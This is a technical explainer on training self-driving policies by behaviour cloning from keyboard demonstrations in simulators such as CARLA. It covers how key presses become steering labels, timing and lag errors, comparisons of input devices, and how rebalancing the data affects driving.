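# Learning to Drive from Keyboard Demonstrations in Simulation, and What Imitation Accuracy Says About Safety

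## Learning to drive by copying recorded actions

Behaviour cloning teaches a computer to drive, or to control some other machine, by having it copy recorded actions. A person or a program drives first, while a computer records what the driver could see at each moment and what the driver did. A neural network then learns to predict the action from the view, and after training it takes the driver's place. Behaviour cloning is a form of supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which every training example comes with its answer. It is also the simplest form of imitation learning, a wider family that includes methods for working out what the driver was trying to achieve. Many writers use "behaviour cloning" and "imitation learning" interchangeably.

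The *expert* is the person or program that supplies the actions, and need not be skilled. It may be a student at a keyboard or a script. In Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, the expert was a script, a standard feedback controller that followed a dense string of map points and stopped at red lights. A *demonstration* is a recording of one of the expert's drives, stored as pairs of observation and action. Antonelo and colleagues saved ten pairs a second over ten drives, which gave them 21,287 pairs from about 36 minutes and 8 kilometres of driving. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns an observation into a driving action, and the *label* is the recorded action that the policy should predict for a given frame.

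### One frame through the system

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a complete system small enough to follow frame by frame. Kieto runs CARLA, a driving simulator, in steps of a twentieth of a second. At each step, the code builds an observation frame that combines a camera picture shrunk to 96 by 96 pixels, a coarse overhead map of nearby surfaces made from a simulated lidar (laser rangefinder) scan, a few numbers about the car's motion, and 25 points spaced two metres apart along the middle of the lane ahead.

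The network receives the latest five frames, which cover a quarter of a second of driving, because a single frame doesn't show movement. It has 1.36 million adjustable parameters and produces three outputs: throttle and brake, each between 0 and 1, and steering, between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). CARLA applies these values, computes the car's position a twentieth of a second later, and renders the next frame, which then goes into the network.

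Recording uses the same loop, except that the expert supplies the throttle, brake and steering, and a program saves them with the observation. In Kieto's software, the expert can be either a person at the keyboard or CARLA's built-in autopilot. The published policy learned from about 3.3 hours of autopilot driving. Training uses the stored observations and involves no driving. The network makes a prediction for an observation, and the training program compares it with the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the next prediction closer to the label.

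An observation does not have to include a camera picture. Antonelo and colleagues gave their policy a six-layer overhead image showing the road, the route, the lane edges and the recent state of the traffic lights. A module with access to the city map drew the image. The policy also received a short *state vector*, a list of numbers giving the current speed and the last steering and acceleration commands.

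### The training objective

Write $o_i$ for the $i$-th recorded observation, $a_i$ for its label, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, where $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters. A *loss* $\ell$ is a number that measures how badly a prediction misses its label. Behaviour cloning looks for the parameters that give the smallest average loss over the $N$ recorded pairs:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

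Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, state essentially this objective and assume that the expert does the task well and that a controller which mimics the expert will do it well too. They also identify an implicit assumption, that the observation contains everything that determined the expert's action. This assumption fails at a junction, where the same image can precede a left turn or a right turn, depending on where the driver is going. They therefore gave the network the driver's intention as an extra input, in the form of a command such as "turn right at the next intersection".

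The formula enforces none of this, because it sums only over recorded frames and has no term for a collision or for leaving the lane. A frame in which a wrong action would kill a pedestrian counts as much as a frame of empty straight road, unless the programmer adds weights by hand.

A network with enough parameters can also fit its training recordings without learning anything that carries over to others. Researchers therefore keep some frames, called the *held-out set*, out of training and use them only for scoring. Kieto trained on the first 70% of each recording, counted separately for left, right and straight driving, and held out the remaining 30%, about 71,000 examples. Both parts come from the same drives, so the score measures prediction at new moments on familiar routes, and Kieto uses it only to check the fit.

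### Which key, or how much steering

Actions come in two forms, and the choice affects both the loss and the kind of mistake a policy makes. A *discrete* action is a pick from a short list, such as "left", "straight" or "right". The policy assigns a probability to each option, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's choice, as Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) set out in *Ratatouille*, a paper on robot navigation:

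$$\ell_{\text{discrete}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

If the expert pressed "left", the loss is about 0.11 when the policy gave "left" a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when it gave "left" a probability of 0.1. The policy's *action-prediction accuracy* is the share of frames on which its most probable action matches the expert's action.

A *continuous* action is a quantity, such as a steering value of 0.30. Here the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. A prediction of 0.25 costs 0.0025, and a prediction of 0.10, four times as far off, costs sixteen times as much. Codevilla and colleagues trained on two quantities at once, steering $s$ and acceleration $g$, with a weight $\lambda$ to set their relative importance (hats mark the predictions):

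$$\ell_{\text{continuous}} = (\hat{s} - s)^2 + \lambda\,(\hat{g} - g)^2$$

For continuous controls there is no natural share of correct answers, so researchers report the average prediction error instead.

The two forms overlap. A programmer can divide the steering range into bins and treat each bin as a separate option. Antonelo and colleagues kept steering and acceleration continuous but had the network output a probability distribution over the whole range, which let them use a logarithmic loss. Keyboard data can take either form, since a recorder can save the key pressed or the steering value that the simulator received.

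Suppose half the demonstrations at a fork in the road steer to −0.5 and half to 0.5. A policy that predicts a single steering value minimizes squared error by predicting 0, which sends the car straight at whatever divides the two roads. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a research group's account of its driving policy, describes the same effect, with the averaged path running between the lanes. A discrete policy would give "left" and "right" half the probability each, which preserves both options, but it may switch between them from one frame to the next.

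### Scoring a bend and driving it

Suppose a person takes a 90-degree left bend at 8 metres per second (about 18 miles per hour) by holding the left key, which makes the car follow a circle with a 20-metre radius. The bend takes just under four seconds, or 79 frames at 20 frames a second, all labelled "left". If a policy predicts "straight" on the first five frames and "left" on the other 74, its accuracy on the bend is 94%.

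This is an *open-loop test*, which scores the policy's output but doesn't use it to move the car. The five mistakes therefore don't affect the sixth picture, which comes from the recording and shows a car that began to turn on time.

In a *closed-loop test* the policy drives, so each action changes the next image it receives. For the first five frames, a quarter of a second, the car goes straight and covers two metres. The sixth image is not in the recording, because the car is two metres too far up the old road and still pointing along it. If the policy makes no further mistake and holds "left" for the full quarter turn, the car follows the expert's arc shifted by two metres, so it leaves the bend two metres wide of the expert's line. If the lane is 3.5 metres across and the expert drove in the middle, the centre of the car is now outside the lane. The policy could steer back sooner if it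 responded correctly to the unfamiliar view, but a wrong response would take the car further out, into states even less like the training data. This mismatch between the training data and the states the policy encounters is called distribution shift.

Researchers still use open-loop tests because they are inexpensive, repeatable and safe, but these tests can underrate a good driver. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that several actions may be equally correct in one situation, so similarity to a single expert is a doubtful measure of ability. Kieto calls low error on held-out frames necessary but insufficient evidence of driving ability. Even "necessary" seems a little too strong, because a policy that brakes half a second earlier than the expert has higher error but may be safer. Closed-loop tests measure driving outcomes, such as completed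 routes, collisions, or the distance between infractions.

A closed-loop test needs a way to produce the next picture wherever the car goes. At the chip maker NVIDIA, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, did this with ordinary road video. Their program warped each recorded frame to approximate the view from where the network's steering would have put the car. When the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the program counted an intervention, deducted six seconds from the autonomous driving time and put the car back. Ten interventions in ten minutes would make the drive 90% autonomous. The warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted other cars, trees and buildings, and the one-metre rule kept the virtual car close to the recorded path.

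### Why people record in a simulator

A full driving simulator computes how the car moves, renders the view from any position, and runs the other traffic. It also provides data that a real car would have to estimate, so researchers can count infractions directly. According to *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator of that name, this data includes the car's exact location, the force of any collision, and the share of the car's footprint that lies on a pavement or in an oncoming lane.

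Researchers use simulation mainly because real-world testing is expensive and dangerous. Running even one instrumented car takes funds and staff that most research groups lack, and nobody can responsibly stage a child running into the road. Simulators also already accept key presses as driving commands, so a keyboard study can simulate the car, record the demonstrations and test the policy on one laptop. However, the policy can come to depend on exact information from the simulator. Kieto's policy reads lane-centre points that come from the simulator's own map and the car's true position, so its success in CARLA is little evidence of how well it would drive a car that must find the lane for itself.

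Three simulators recur in this work:

- CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving with traffic, pedestrians, traffic lights and adjustable weather.
- MetaDrive, which Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MetaDrive*, gives up realistic graphics for speed and variety, assembling endless new road maps from standard blocks and running at up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary PC.
- The Udacity simulator is a simple track-driving program that the online school Udacity built to teach its students behaviour cloning, and whose source code it released in February 2017, as reported in Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017).

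Packt, a publisher of programming textbooks, has readers drive the Udacity car with the keyboard and tells them the network will drive as well as they did. Careless driving does produce bad labels, but the policy that turned late in the bend had learned from an expert who made no mistakes.

### From ALVINN to 2026

In the late 1980s Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained a network with 29 hidden units to steer a converted Chevrolet van from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser scan. A program drew the original 1,200 training images and computed the correct steering for each, so no human driving was recorded. On new artificial images the network came within two of its 45 steering positions of the right answer about 90% of the time, and it drove the van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. At forks its output could swing between the two roads. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial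 Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human driver in under five minutes. NVIDIA revived the approach in 2016 with a network, later named PilotNet, that Bojarski and colleagues trained on selections from about 72 hours of human driving. It steered for about 98% of the time on a typical road drive, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The first CARLA paper, in 2017, included an imitation-trained driver that did about as well on most tasks as a conventional system with separate modules for perception, planning and control.

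In 2026 imitation is still the usual starting point for driving policies. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from NVIDIA, describes behaviour cloning as the dominant approach, though it also catalogues ways to go beyond it. KE:SAI's policy, released in November, learned purely by imitation from about 1,800 hours of human driving. It trained in under a day on a single eight-processor machine and matched the best published policies of its kind on six benchmarks. Other groups use imitation for only part of the job. The system in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026) copies the expert's path but picks its speed with a separate function trained on physical safety constraints. Many researchers combine imitation with reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards instead of labels. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui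 and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in testing from offline scores towards closed-loop benchmarks.

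## How a key press becomes a training label

A keyboard reports only whether each key is up or down. A simulated car needs a steering value between full left and full right, so code has to convert the key states into that value. The training label therefore depends on that code as well as on the driver.

### Two conversion rules

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *E2E Parking Dataset*, describe the keyboard controls of an earlier project that taught a policy to park in CARLA. While a steering key is down, the script changes a stored value $c$ by 0.0005 for every millisecond that passes, downwards for left and upwards for right. It stops $c$ at 0.7 in either direction, rounds it to one decimal place and sends the result to the simulator. When the driver lets go, $c$ drops straight to zero. It also drops to zero when the driver presses the key for the opposite direction, and then grows the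 other way. If $\Delta$ is the number of milliseconds since the last frame, the rule is:

$$c \leftarrow \begin{cases} \operatorname{clip}_{[-0.7,\,0.7]}(c - 0.0005\,\Delta) & \text{left key down and } c \le 0 \\ \operatorname{clip}_{[-0.7,\,0.7]}(c + 0.0005\,\Delta) & \text{only right key down and } c \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad s = \operatorname{round}(c,\,1)$$

Here "clip" keeps a value inside the limits shown, and $s$ is the steering value that the car receives. The throttle also rises gradually, by 0.05 per frame to at most 0.5, and the brake rises by 0.2 per frame to at most 1. Both return to zero on release. Because the pedal values change per frame and the steering changes per millisecond, the throttle reaches its limit in half a second at 20 frames per second and in a sixth of a second at 60, while the steering takes the same time at both rates.

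Bi and Wang (2026), in *CommonRoad-Game*, use a different rule. Their program lets a person drive among automated cars, mainly to test the planning software in those cars. Write $b_L$ and $b_R$ for the left and right keys, each 1 when down and 0 when up, and $\Delta t$ for the length of one simulation step in seconds, typically 0.01. The steering value follows

$$s \leftarrow \begin{cases} \operatorname{clip}_{[-0.65,\,0.65]}\big(s + 2.0\,(b_L - b_R)\,\Delta t\big) & \text{at least one key down} \\ \operatorname{sgn}(s)\,\max\big(0,\ |s| - 3.5\,\Delta t\big) & \text{both keys up} \end{cases}$$

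Steering builds up at 2.0 units a second to a limit of 0.65, then runs back to zero at 3.5 units a second once both keys are up. The throttle $p_{\text{th}}$ and brake $p_{\text{br}}$ follow the same pattern between 0 and 1:

$$p_{\text{th}} \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(p_{\text{th}} + [1.8\,\beta - 2.2\,(1-\beta)]\,\Delta t\big)$$

$$p_{\text{br}} \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(p_{\text{br}} + [2.5\,b_{\text{br}} - 2.2\,(1-b_{\text{br}})]\,\Delta t\big)$$

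The term $b_{\text{br}}$ is 1 when the brake key is down. The term $\beta$ is 1 only when the throttle key is down and the brake key is up, so braking takes precedence if the driver holds both. Braking takes 0.4 seconds to reach its maximum.

### A quarter-second press

Suppose the driver holds "left" for 0.25 seconds. The parking script multiplies 250 milliseconds by 0.0005 to get 0.125, which it rounds to a label of 0.1. CommonRoad-Game uses a rate of 2.0 per second, so the same key press produces a label of 0.50, five times as large.

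The two simulators convert these numbers into front-wheel angles in different ways, so the car in CommonRoad-Game does not necessarily turn five times as sharply. But the gap remains relative to each script's own limit, since the press takes the parking script a seventh of the way to full steering and CommonRoad-Game more than three quarters of the way. The signs also differ. Left is negative in CARLA and positive in CommonRoad-Game, so anyone who merges recordings from the two must flip the signs in one of them. The table shows only magnitudes.

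| What the driver does | Parking script | CommonRoad-Game |
|---|---|---|
| Holds left for 0.05 s | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| Holds left for 0.25 s | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Holds left for 1 s | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Holds left for 2 s | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Lets go after 0.25 s | zero at the next frame | zero after a further 0.14 s |
| Switches to right after 0.25 s | zero at the next frame, then grows to the right | zero after a further 0.25 s, then grows to the right |
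| Holds both keys | steers left | keeps its current value |

When the driver releases a key, the parking script's label drops to zero immediately. CommonRoad-Game's label falls gradually, and the program is still sending 0.15 a tenth of a second later. CommonRoad-Game also returns the steering to the centre more slowly when the driver presses the opposite key than when the driver only releases the key.

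Small differences in code change these results. The file *carla_car.py* (soulslicer, 2021) is a modified copy of CARLA's manual-control program with the same steering rule as the parking script. It checks the left key first, so the car steers left when both keys are down. The file also contains a second keyboard routine, which the program no longer calls, that doesn't reset the steering when the driver changes direction. Under that routine, a driver who had built up 0.5 of left steering would need to hold the right key for a full second to straighten the wheels.

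CARLA's tutorial *Pygame for vehicle control* uses another rule. It adds 0.03 to the steering value at each simulation step while a key is down, and after release it cuts the value to a fifth at each step. One line computes the value capped at 0.7 but never stores the result, so the steering keeps growing. At the tutorial's 20 steps a second, a three-second press produces 1.8 on a scale that ends at 1. Someone who copied this code to collect demonstrations would save labels beyond the steering wheel's limit.

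### Zeros, taps and hidden time

The parking script labels every frame without a steering key down as exactly zero. It also rounds values below 0.05 down to zero, so roughly the first tenth of a second of every press gets the same label. Most driving is nearly straight, so zeros dominate keyboard recordings, and some projects delete part of them before training. A person with a steering wheel constantly makes small corrections and rarely produces an exact zero.

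In the parking script, holding a key makes the turn tighten for about 1.3 seconds, so a driver who wants a constant curve has to tap. Suppose a gentle bend needs constant steering of 0.05. The script can't send 0.05, but the driver can average it by repeatedly holding the key for 0.3 seconds and releasing it for 0.1. At ten frames a second, the labels then repeat the sequence 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0. Half the labels are 0 and half are twice what the bend needs, while the view through the windscreen barely changes. A policy that minimizes squared error will settle near 0.05 for all of these frames, which is the right answer in this case. A policy that picks from a list of recorded steering values can't choose 0.05, because it never appears in the data.

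Saving the keys instead of the steering values raises a different problem. In CommonRoad-Game, a driver who wants to hold the steering around some level below the limit must balance a rise of 2.0 a second against a fall of 3.5 a second. If the key is down for a fraction $f$ of the time, then

$$2.0\,f = 3.5\,(1-f), \quad\text{so}\quad f = \frac{3.5}{5.5} \approx 0.64$$

The level doesn't appear in this equation, so a driver who taps through a gentle bend at 0.2 and one who taps through a tight bend at 0.5 both have the key down on 64% of frames. They differ in how long they held the first press, and a policy that learns only how often people press "left" in each kind of bend would miss that difference.

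The same gap affects steering values. Two frames can show almost the same view of the road even though the driver has held "left" for a quarter of a second in one and a full second in the other. The parking script labels them 0.1 and 0.5. A single image can't show how long a key has been held, so a policy that sees one image at a time can't get both labels right.

Giving the policy some history helps. Kieto's five frames would show part of a press, but they cover only a quarter of a second, and the parking script's label climbs for more than a second. Antonelo and colleagues supplied the previous steering command directly. But a policy given the previous command could predict most of the parking script's labels correctly by repeating it, without using the road. At ten frames a second, the label changes on only every second frame while it is climbing and hardly changes the rest of the time.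 Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, gave their networks no history partly to avoid misleading correlations of this kind, and accepted that this limited what the networks could do.

### Labels that lag the scene

People take time to react. If a car ahead brakes suddenly, the driver presses the brake key a few frames later, and the recorder pairs the press with that later frame. The recorder labels the frames in between "no braking", even though they already show the brake lights.

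If the delay is $d$ frames, the action recorded at frame $i+d$ is the response to the picture at frame $i$. The obvious fix is to move every label back by $d$ frames and train on the pairs $(o_i,\, a_{i+d})$ instead of $(o_i,\, a_i)$. Kanervisto and colleagues tested this on recordings of people playing Atari games and the shooter *Doom*. They trained networks with different shifts and had each one play.

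The results varied with how people had made the recordings. In one Atari collection, performance improved significantly in three of the five games, most of all with a shift of five frames, or about 83 milliseconds. *Ms. Pac-Man* hardly changed at moderate shifts, and *Video Pinball* did best with no shift, though its network played worse than random button presses. In a second Atari collection, the game had waited for the player to act. The gains there were smaller and came at two frames, about 33 milliseconds, which would make sense if the delay comes from human reflexes. In *Doom*, a shift of two frames, or 114 milliseconds at that recording's slower frame rate, gave a slight improvement. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend moving labels 100 milliseconds earlier.

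For driving, this is only a reasonable starting guess. The paper included a driving game, *BeamNG.drive*, which people played with four keys, but the shift tests didn't cover it. A hundred milliseconds is two frames at 20 frames a second and 0.8 metres of road at 8 metres per second, so the correction is large enough to matter. But drivers see most bends coming and can press a key early to allow for the slow build-up of steering. Kanervisto and colleagues note that players sometimes act before the event they have planned for. If drivers do this, a single shift that corrects the labels for sudden braking would make the labels for ordinary bends less accurate.

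The conversion script also adds a delay. In the parking script, rounding keeps a press from affecting the steering for about 100 milliseconds. CARLA's tutorial reads the keyboard after sending the controls for the current step, which delays each press by 50 milliseconds. Recorded steering values include both the driver's delay and the script's, but recorded key presses include only the driver's, so the correct time shift depends on which the recorder saves.

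### Saving the right pair

The recorder can take the label from more than two points between the key and the engine. When a driver holds the throttle key in CommonRoad-Game for a quarter of a second, the key state is 1, the simulated pedal is at 0.45, and the engine delivers about 83% of the available force. The force is that high because Bi and Wang pass the pedal value through a curve that responds strongly to light pressure. A policy must send its output to the same point where the recorder took its labels. Otherwise the car applies the conversion twice or not at all.

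Kanervisto and colleagues avoided this problem by working entirely with keys. Their tool records the screen and the player's key presses. When the network plays, the tool presses the keys that the network outputs, so the game's own code converts the key presses in both cases.

A recorder that samples too slowly can miss short key presses. Gao and colleagues sampled ten times a second. In CommonRoad-Game, a 0.06-second tap raises the steering to 0.12, and the steering returns to zero within a tenth of a second of the key going down, so a recorder sampling at that rate could miss it. A policy with finer steering output can't recover detail missing from the labels. The parking policy chooses among 201 steering values, but its labels are in steps of 0.1 from −0.7 to 0.7, so the training data can contain only 15 of those values.

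Timing is a less visible source of error. If the simulator runs freely while a separate program collects images and key presses, an image and a command that arrive together may come from different moments. CARLA's tutorial uses synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the program before each step, and each lasts exactly 0.05 seconds of simulated time. The program can then save one image and one command per step.

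Synchronous mode keeps the pairs together, but it doesn't keep simulated time in line with real time, and the driver presses keys in real time. Suppose a slow computer needs 0.1 seconds to produce each 0.05-second step. The driver then sees the car move at half speed. The manual-control program that soulslicer posted measures presses in real milliseconds, so holding a key for five steps, a quarter-second of simulated driving, would add 0.25 to the steering instead of the 0.125 it would add on a computer fast enough to run in real time.

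Bi and Wang measured how far simulated time can drift from real time. With a simple loop that aimed for 10-millisecond steps, the gap reached two seconds. Their corrected version waits for a scheduled moment before each step, skips drawing the picture when it falls behind, and moves the car according to the real time elapsed. Its largest error was 91 milliseconds in the paper's table but about 200 in the text, and 38% of its steps still overran their time budget. The test used one scenario with planning software running alongside, so timing might be better in a plain recording session.

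The correct label also depends on what the simulator does between commands. By default, CARLA keeps applying the last command until a new one arrives. CARLA's *release 0.9.4* (2019) added a setting that instead returns throttle, steering and brake to zero on every frame without a new command. A recorder that writes a zero whenever it receives no command would therefore be correct only if the default has been changed.

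Sometimes the commands never reach the recorder. Learn-to-Race is a racing simulator with a Python interface. In a post on its forum, *Get input actions given directly to simulator for creating Imitation Learning data*, shivansh_beohar reported that the built-in function for manual recording returned observations but no actions. The keyboard was sending commands straight to the simulator, so they did not pass through the Python code that saved the data. Another user pointed out that holding the brake eventually put the car into reverse when a person drove inside the game, whereas the car in the training environment never moved backwards. Recovering the missing key presses would therefore have produced labels for a car that behaved differently. shivansh_beohar solved both problems with a small program that read the keyboard, passed each command through the Python interface, showed the resulting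 image and saved the command and image together.

Commands that are all recorded one frame late are harder to notice than missing actions, because the file looks normal. One way to catch such errors is to replay the recorded commands in the simulator from the same starting point and check that the car follows the original path.

### Keyboard, gamepad or wheel

Gao and colleagues found key presses a poor fit for smooth parking, so they replaced the keyboard with an Xbox controller, which might seem a remedy for many of these problems. The driver using it parked with an average position error of 0.13 metres, compared with 0.23 for the original keyboard driver, but was about two seconds slower. The drivers were different people, though, so the second may simply have been more careful. The policy trained on these more precise demonstrations succeeded in 85% of parking attempts, compared with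 91% for the original policy.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared three devices more directly in an appendix to *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. Five students with driving licences and video-game experience trained policies in MetaDrive using a steering wheel, a gamepad and a keyboard. They practised with every device first and used them in random order. During training, the policy drove and the student took over when necessary. The policy learned through either HACO, an earlier method, or PVP, the new one. Each run lasted 40,000 steps, a little over an hour of simulated driving. The collision figures below count the steps in which the car hits something.

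| Device | Method | Share of steps driven by the person | Collision count in training | Collision count per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | HACO | 53% | 42 | 1.45 | 36% |
| Wheel | PVP | 26% | 12 | 1.54 | 81% |
| Gamepad | HACO | 71% | 55 | 1.97 | 0% |
| Gamepad | PVP | 19% | 21 | 1.31 | 92% |
| Keyboard | HACO | 48% | 130 | 1.65 | 14% |
| Keyboard | PVP | 37% | 76 | 0.90 | 86% |

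Measured by completed drives, the wheel ranks first under HACO and last under PVP. Under PVP, the keyboard policy collided least in testing, although its training run had six times as many collisions as the wheel's. Peng and colleagues attribute the gamepad's failure under HACO to people's tendency to push the stick all the way, because HACO handles extreme values poorly. On a keyboard, each press changes the steering by a small increment, so extremes are less common. If that explanation is right, label quality depends on the combination of device, conversion code and learning method.

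The differences between devices under PVP are also small. The table gives no spread, but in the main results the keyboard figure is 86% with a standard deviation of 4 points, so a gap of five or six points could easily be chance. Peng and colleagues reported the best saved version of each policy, which inflates all the numbers. Most importantly for behaviour cloning, these policies learned from interventions, not from complete recorded drives. In the paper's one cloning result for the keyboard version of the task, a policy trained on 30,000 steps of human driving completed 7% of its test drives. There is no matching result for the wheel or the gamepad, so this low score can't be attributed to the keyboard.

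In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024) had seven experts in remote driving steer a one-tenth-scale car around a 30-metre track. The experts took a median of 80 seconds with a steering wheel and 101 seconds with a mouse and keyboard. However, the median workload score, from a standard questionnaire, was 53 for the wheel and 34 for the mouse and keyboard, and most of the experts liked the wheel least.

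This is weak evidence about keyboards, because nobody used one to steer. The experts clicked a path on a map with the mouse, the car followed it, and the keys controlled only the speed. The steering wheel's speed buttons were on its rim, and drivers lost track of them in corners. Wolf and colleagues call the workload difference significant but report a p-value of 0.2033, above the usual limit of 0.05. They also call the effect strong, but its size is 0.51, compared with about 0.9 for the other differences they report as significant. The car never exceeded 0.35 metres per second, no one hit anything, and the researchers collected no training data.

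A wheel removes some of the keyboard's faults, because it can hold a constant angle and its position doesn't depend on how long the driver has pressed a key. But software still converts that position into a number. CommonRoad-Game reads the wheel in direct proportion, so half of full lock gives 0.5. The program that soulslicer posted takes the tangent of half the wheel's reading, which gives about 0.26 at the same position and never more than 0.55. To find out whether a wheel produces better training data, researchers would need to have the same people drive the same routes with each device, train a policy on equal amounts of each recording, and let those policies drive, which none of these studies did.

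## A keyboard-trained driver from recording to test

Samak, Samak and Kandhasamy (2020), in *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning*, recorded keyboard driving in a modified copy of the Udacity simulator, trained a small network on it and tested the network in closed loop by letting it steer. The network has 14,065 adjustable parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kieto's. The work is now mainly of historical interest, but the paper describes each data preparation step in unusual detail, so a reader can see what each one does to the demonstrations.

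### Three tasks and two drivers

Samak and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three tasks. The first was to stay on a smooth race track with a few sharp turns and a bridge. The second was to keep to the lane on a bumpy mountain road with blind turns and heavy shadows. The third was to drive the same race track with 20 traffic cones on it, which blocked about half the road where they were placed.

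| Task | Laps recorded | Frames | Training frames | Held-out frames | Zero-steering frames deleted per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race track | 10 | 12,101 | 9,680 | 2,421 | 70% |
| Mountain road | 20 | 50,911 | 40,728 | 10,183 | 80% |
| Cones | 20 | 25,471 | 20,376 | 5,095 | 80% |

The paper's first two authors shared the driving, using an ordinary keyboard, so that the policy wouldn't copy one person's habits. The program saved the steering value and the camera images 1.5 times a second. Samak and colleagues chose this low rate because neighbouring frames look almost the same. But at the 30 km/h speed limit, the car travels 5.6 metres between frames, and the program can miss a key press shorter than two-thirds of a second.

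At the stated rate of 1.5 frames a second, recording 12,101 frames would take 2 hours and 14 minutes, or more than 13 minutes a lap. That seems long for a race track at this driving speed, so the recorder may have run faster than the paper states.

Samak and colleagues randomly split the frames, using 80% for training and holding out 20%. They picked the random seed so that both parts had nearly the same mix of steering values. The held-out frames are easier to predict because they come from the same laps as the training frames, often from adjacent moments.

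### Thinning out the zeros

Steering in this simulator returns to zero when the driver releases the key, so most steering labels in all three recordings were zero. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) warns that a network trained on mostly straight driving could predict zero for every frame and still have a low average error. If 70% of the labels are exactly zero, their median is zero, and the median is the constant prediction with the smallest mean absolute error. For squared error, the best constant is the mean, which is also near zero when left and right turns balance.

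Samak and colleagues dealt with this by deletion. On each pass through the training data, their program removes a random fraction $\lambda$ of the frames whose steering is exactly zero. If 7,000 of 10,000 frames are zeros and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the program removes 5,600 of them, and the share of zeros falls from 70% to 32%. The next pass removes a different random selection, so over a long training run almost every frame gets used. On average, the policy minimizes a weighted sum, in which $\ell_i$ is the loss on frame $i$:

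$$\sum_{a_i \neq 0} \ell_i \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{a_i = 0} \ell_i$$

They set $\lambda$ by looking at a histogram of the steering values and kept some of the zeros because a policy needs them to drive smoothly on straights.

Deleting zeros biases keyboard data toward sharper steering, because zeros also occur between taps in the middle of bends. In the gentle bend from the previous section, the labels repeat the sequence 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and average 0.05. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, each zero counts for a fifth of a frame, and the average becomes 0.2 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.083. A policy that sees single images and minimizes squared error would learn to steer two-thirds more than the driver did. The size of this bias in the Udacity recordings depends on how often the drivers tapped.

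Kieto smooths the keyboard steering labels before saving them. At each step, a filter moves the label a fifth of the way towards the raw value, and a second rule limits how fast it can change. When the driver releases a key, the label fades over several frames, so short gaps between taps don't become exact zeros. Kieto also balances the recordings by manoeuvre, with quotas for left turns, right turns and straight driving, but 89% of the five-frame training examples are still straight because a 30-second recording of a turn consists mostly of driving to and from the junction.

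### Does balancing improve driving?

Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues (2018), in *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera*, measured the effect using over 200 hours of driving in real cars. They trained the same network on different selections of frames, tested each version in a simulator built from road video, and rated it with NVIDIA's score, which deducts six seconds of autonomous driving for each intervention.

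| Training selection | Urban roads | Highways and country roads | Sharp turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | 99.3% | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| About half the straight frames removed | 98.9% | 97.7% | 83.7% |
| About 85% of the straight frames removed | 99.5% | 97.2% | 87.5% |
| Sharp-steering frames repeated | 98% | 91.8% | 82.5% |
| No network, always straight | 8% | 14% | 0% |

Removing 85% of the straight frames cut the interventions in eight minutes of sharp turns from about 21 to 10. On highways and country roads, the same change raised interventions from about 5 to 11 in 39 minutes, although the difference looks negligible as a percentage. Repeating the rare frames overcorrected and did worse than deletion in every setting.

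Two CARLA studies with scripted experts have conflicting results. Antonelo and colleagues weighted each frame by the inverse of its action's estimated frequency. The rarest action was the burst of acceleration after a light turned green. The weighted policy completed all ten routes in the training town without an infraction, while the unweighted one had an average driving score of 81 out of 100. The weighted policy also drove better in a town that wasn't used for training.

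In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to predict a target speed. Its driving score rose from 82 to 85 when they removed the class weights, so that every speed counted equally. The most common target speed in their data was zero, which covers both waiting at a red light and stopping for a pedestrian. Low weights on this class meant that training penalized mistakes in both situations less.

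These results are consistent if the useful frames have rare labels in one study and common labels in the other. Zimmerlin and colleagues therefore tried a different rule, keeping every frame in which the target speed or the planned path changed noticeably from the frame before, plus 14% of the rest. This halved the dataset, and the driving score on secret test routes rose from 5.2 to 5.6. A rule like this might suit keyboard data better than deleting zeros at random, since it would keep the zero at the moment the driver releases the key and thin out the long runs of zeros on straight roads.

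### Both directions and mirrored images

Driving one way round a closed track gives mostly left turns or mostly right turns. For the race track, Samak and colleagues drove five laps each way. They also mirrored half the centre-camera images at random and reversed the sign of the steering, so left-hand bends became right-hand ones. For the cones, they used only mirroring.

The mountain road got neither treatment. Its left and right turns were already nearly balanced, and a mirrored image would have shown the car in the opposite lane, contrary to the instruction to keep to its own. The mountain policy therefore learned only from views of the road in one direction.

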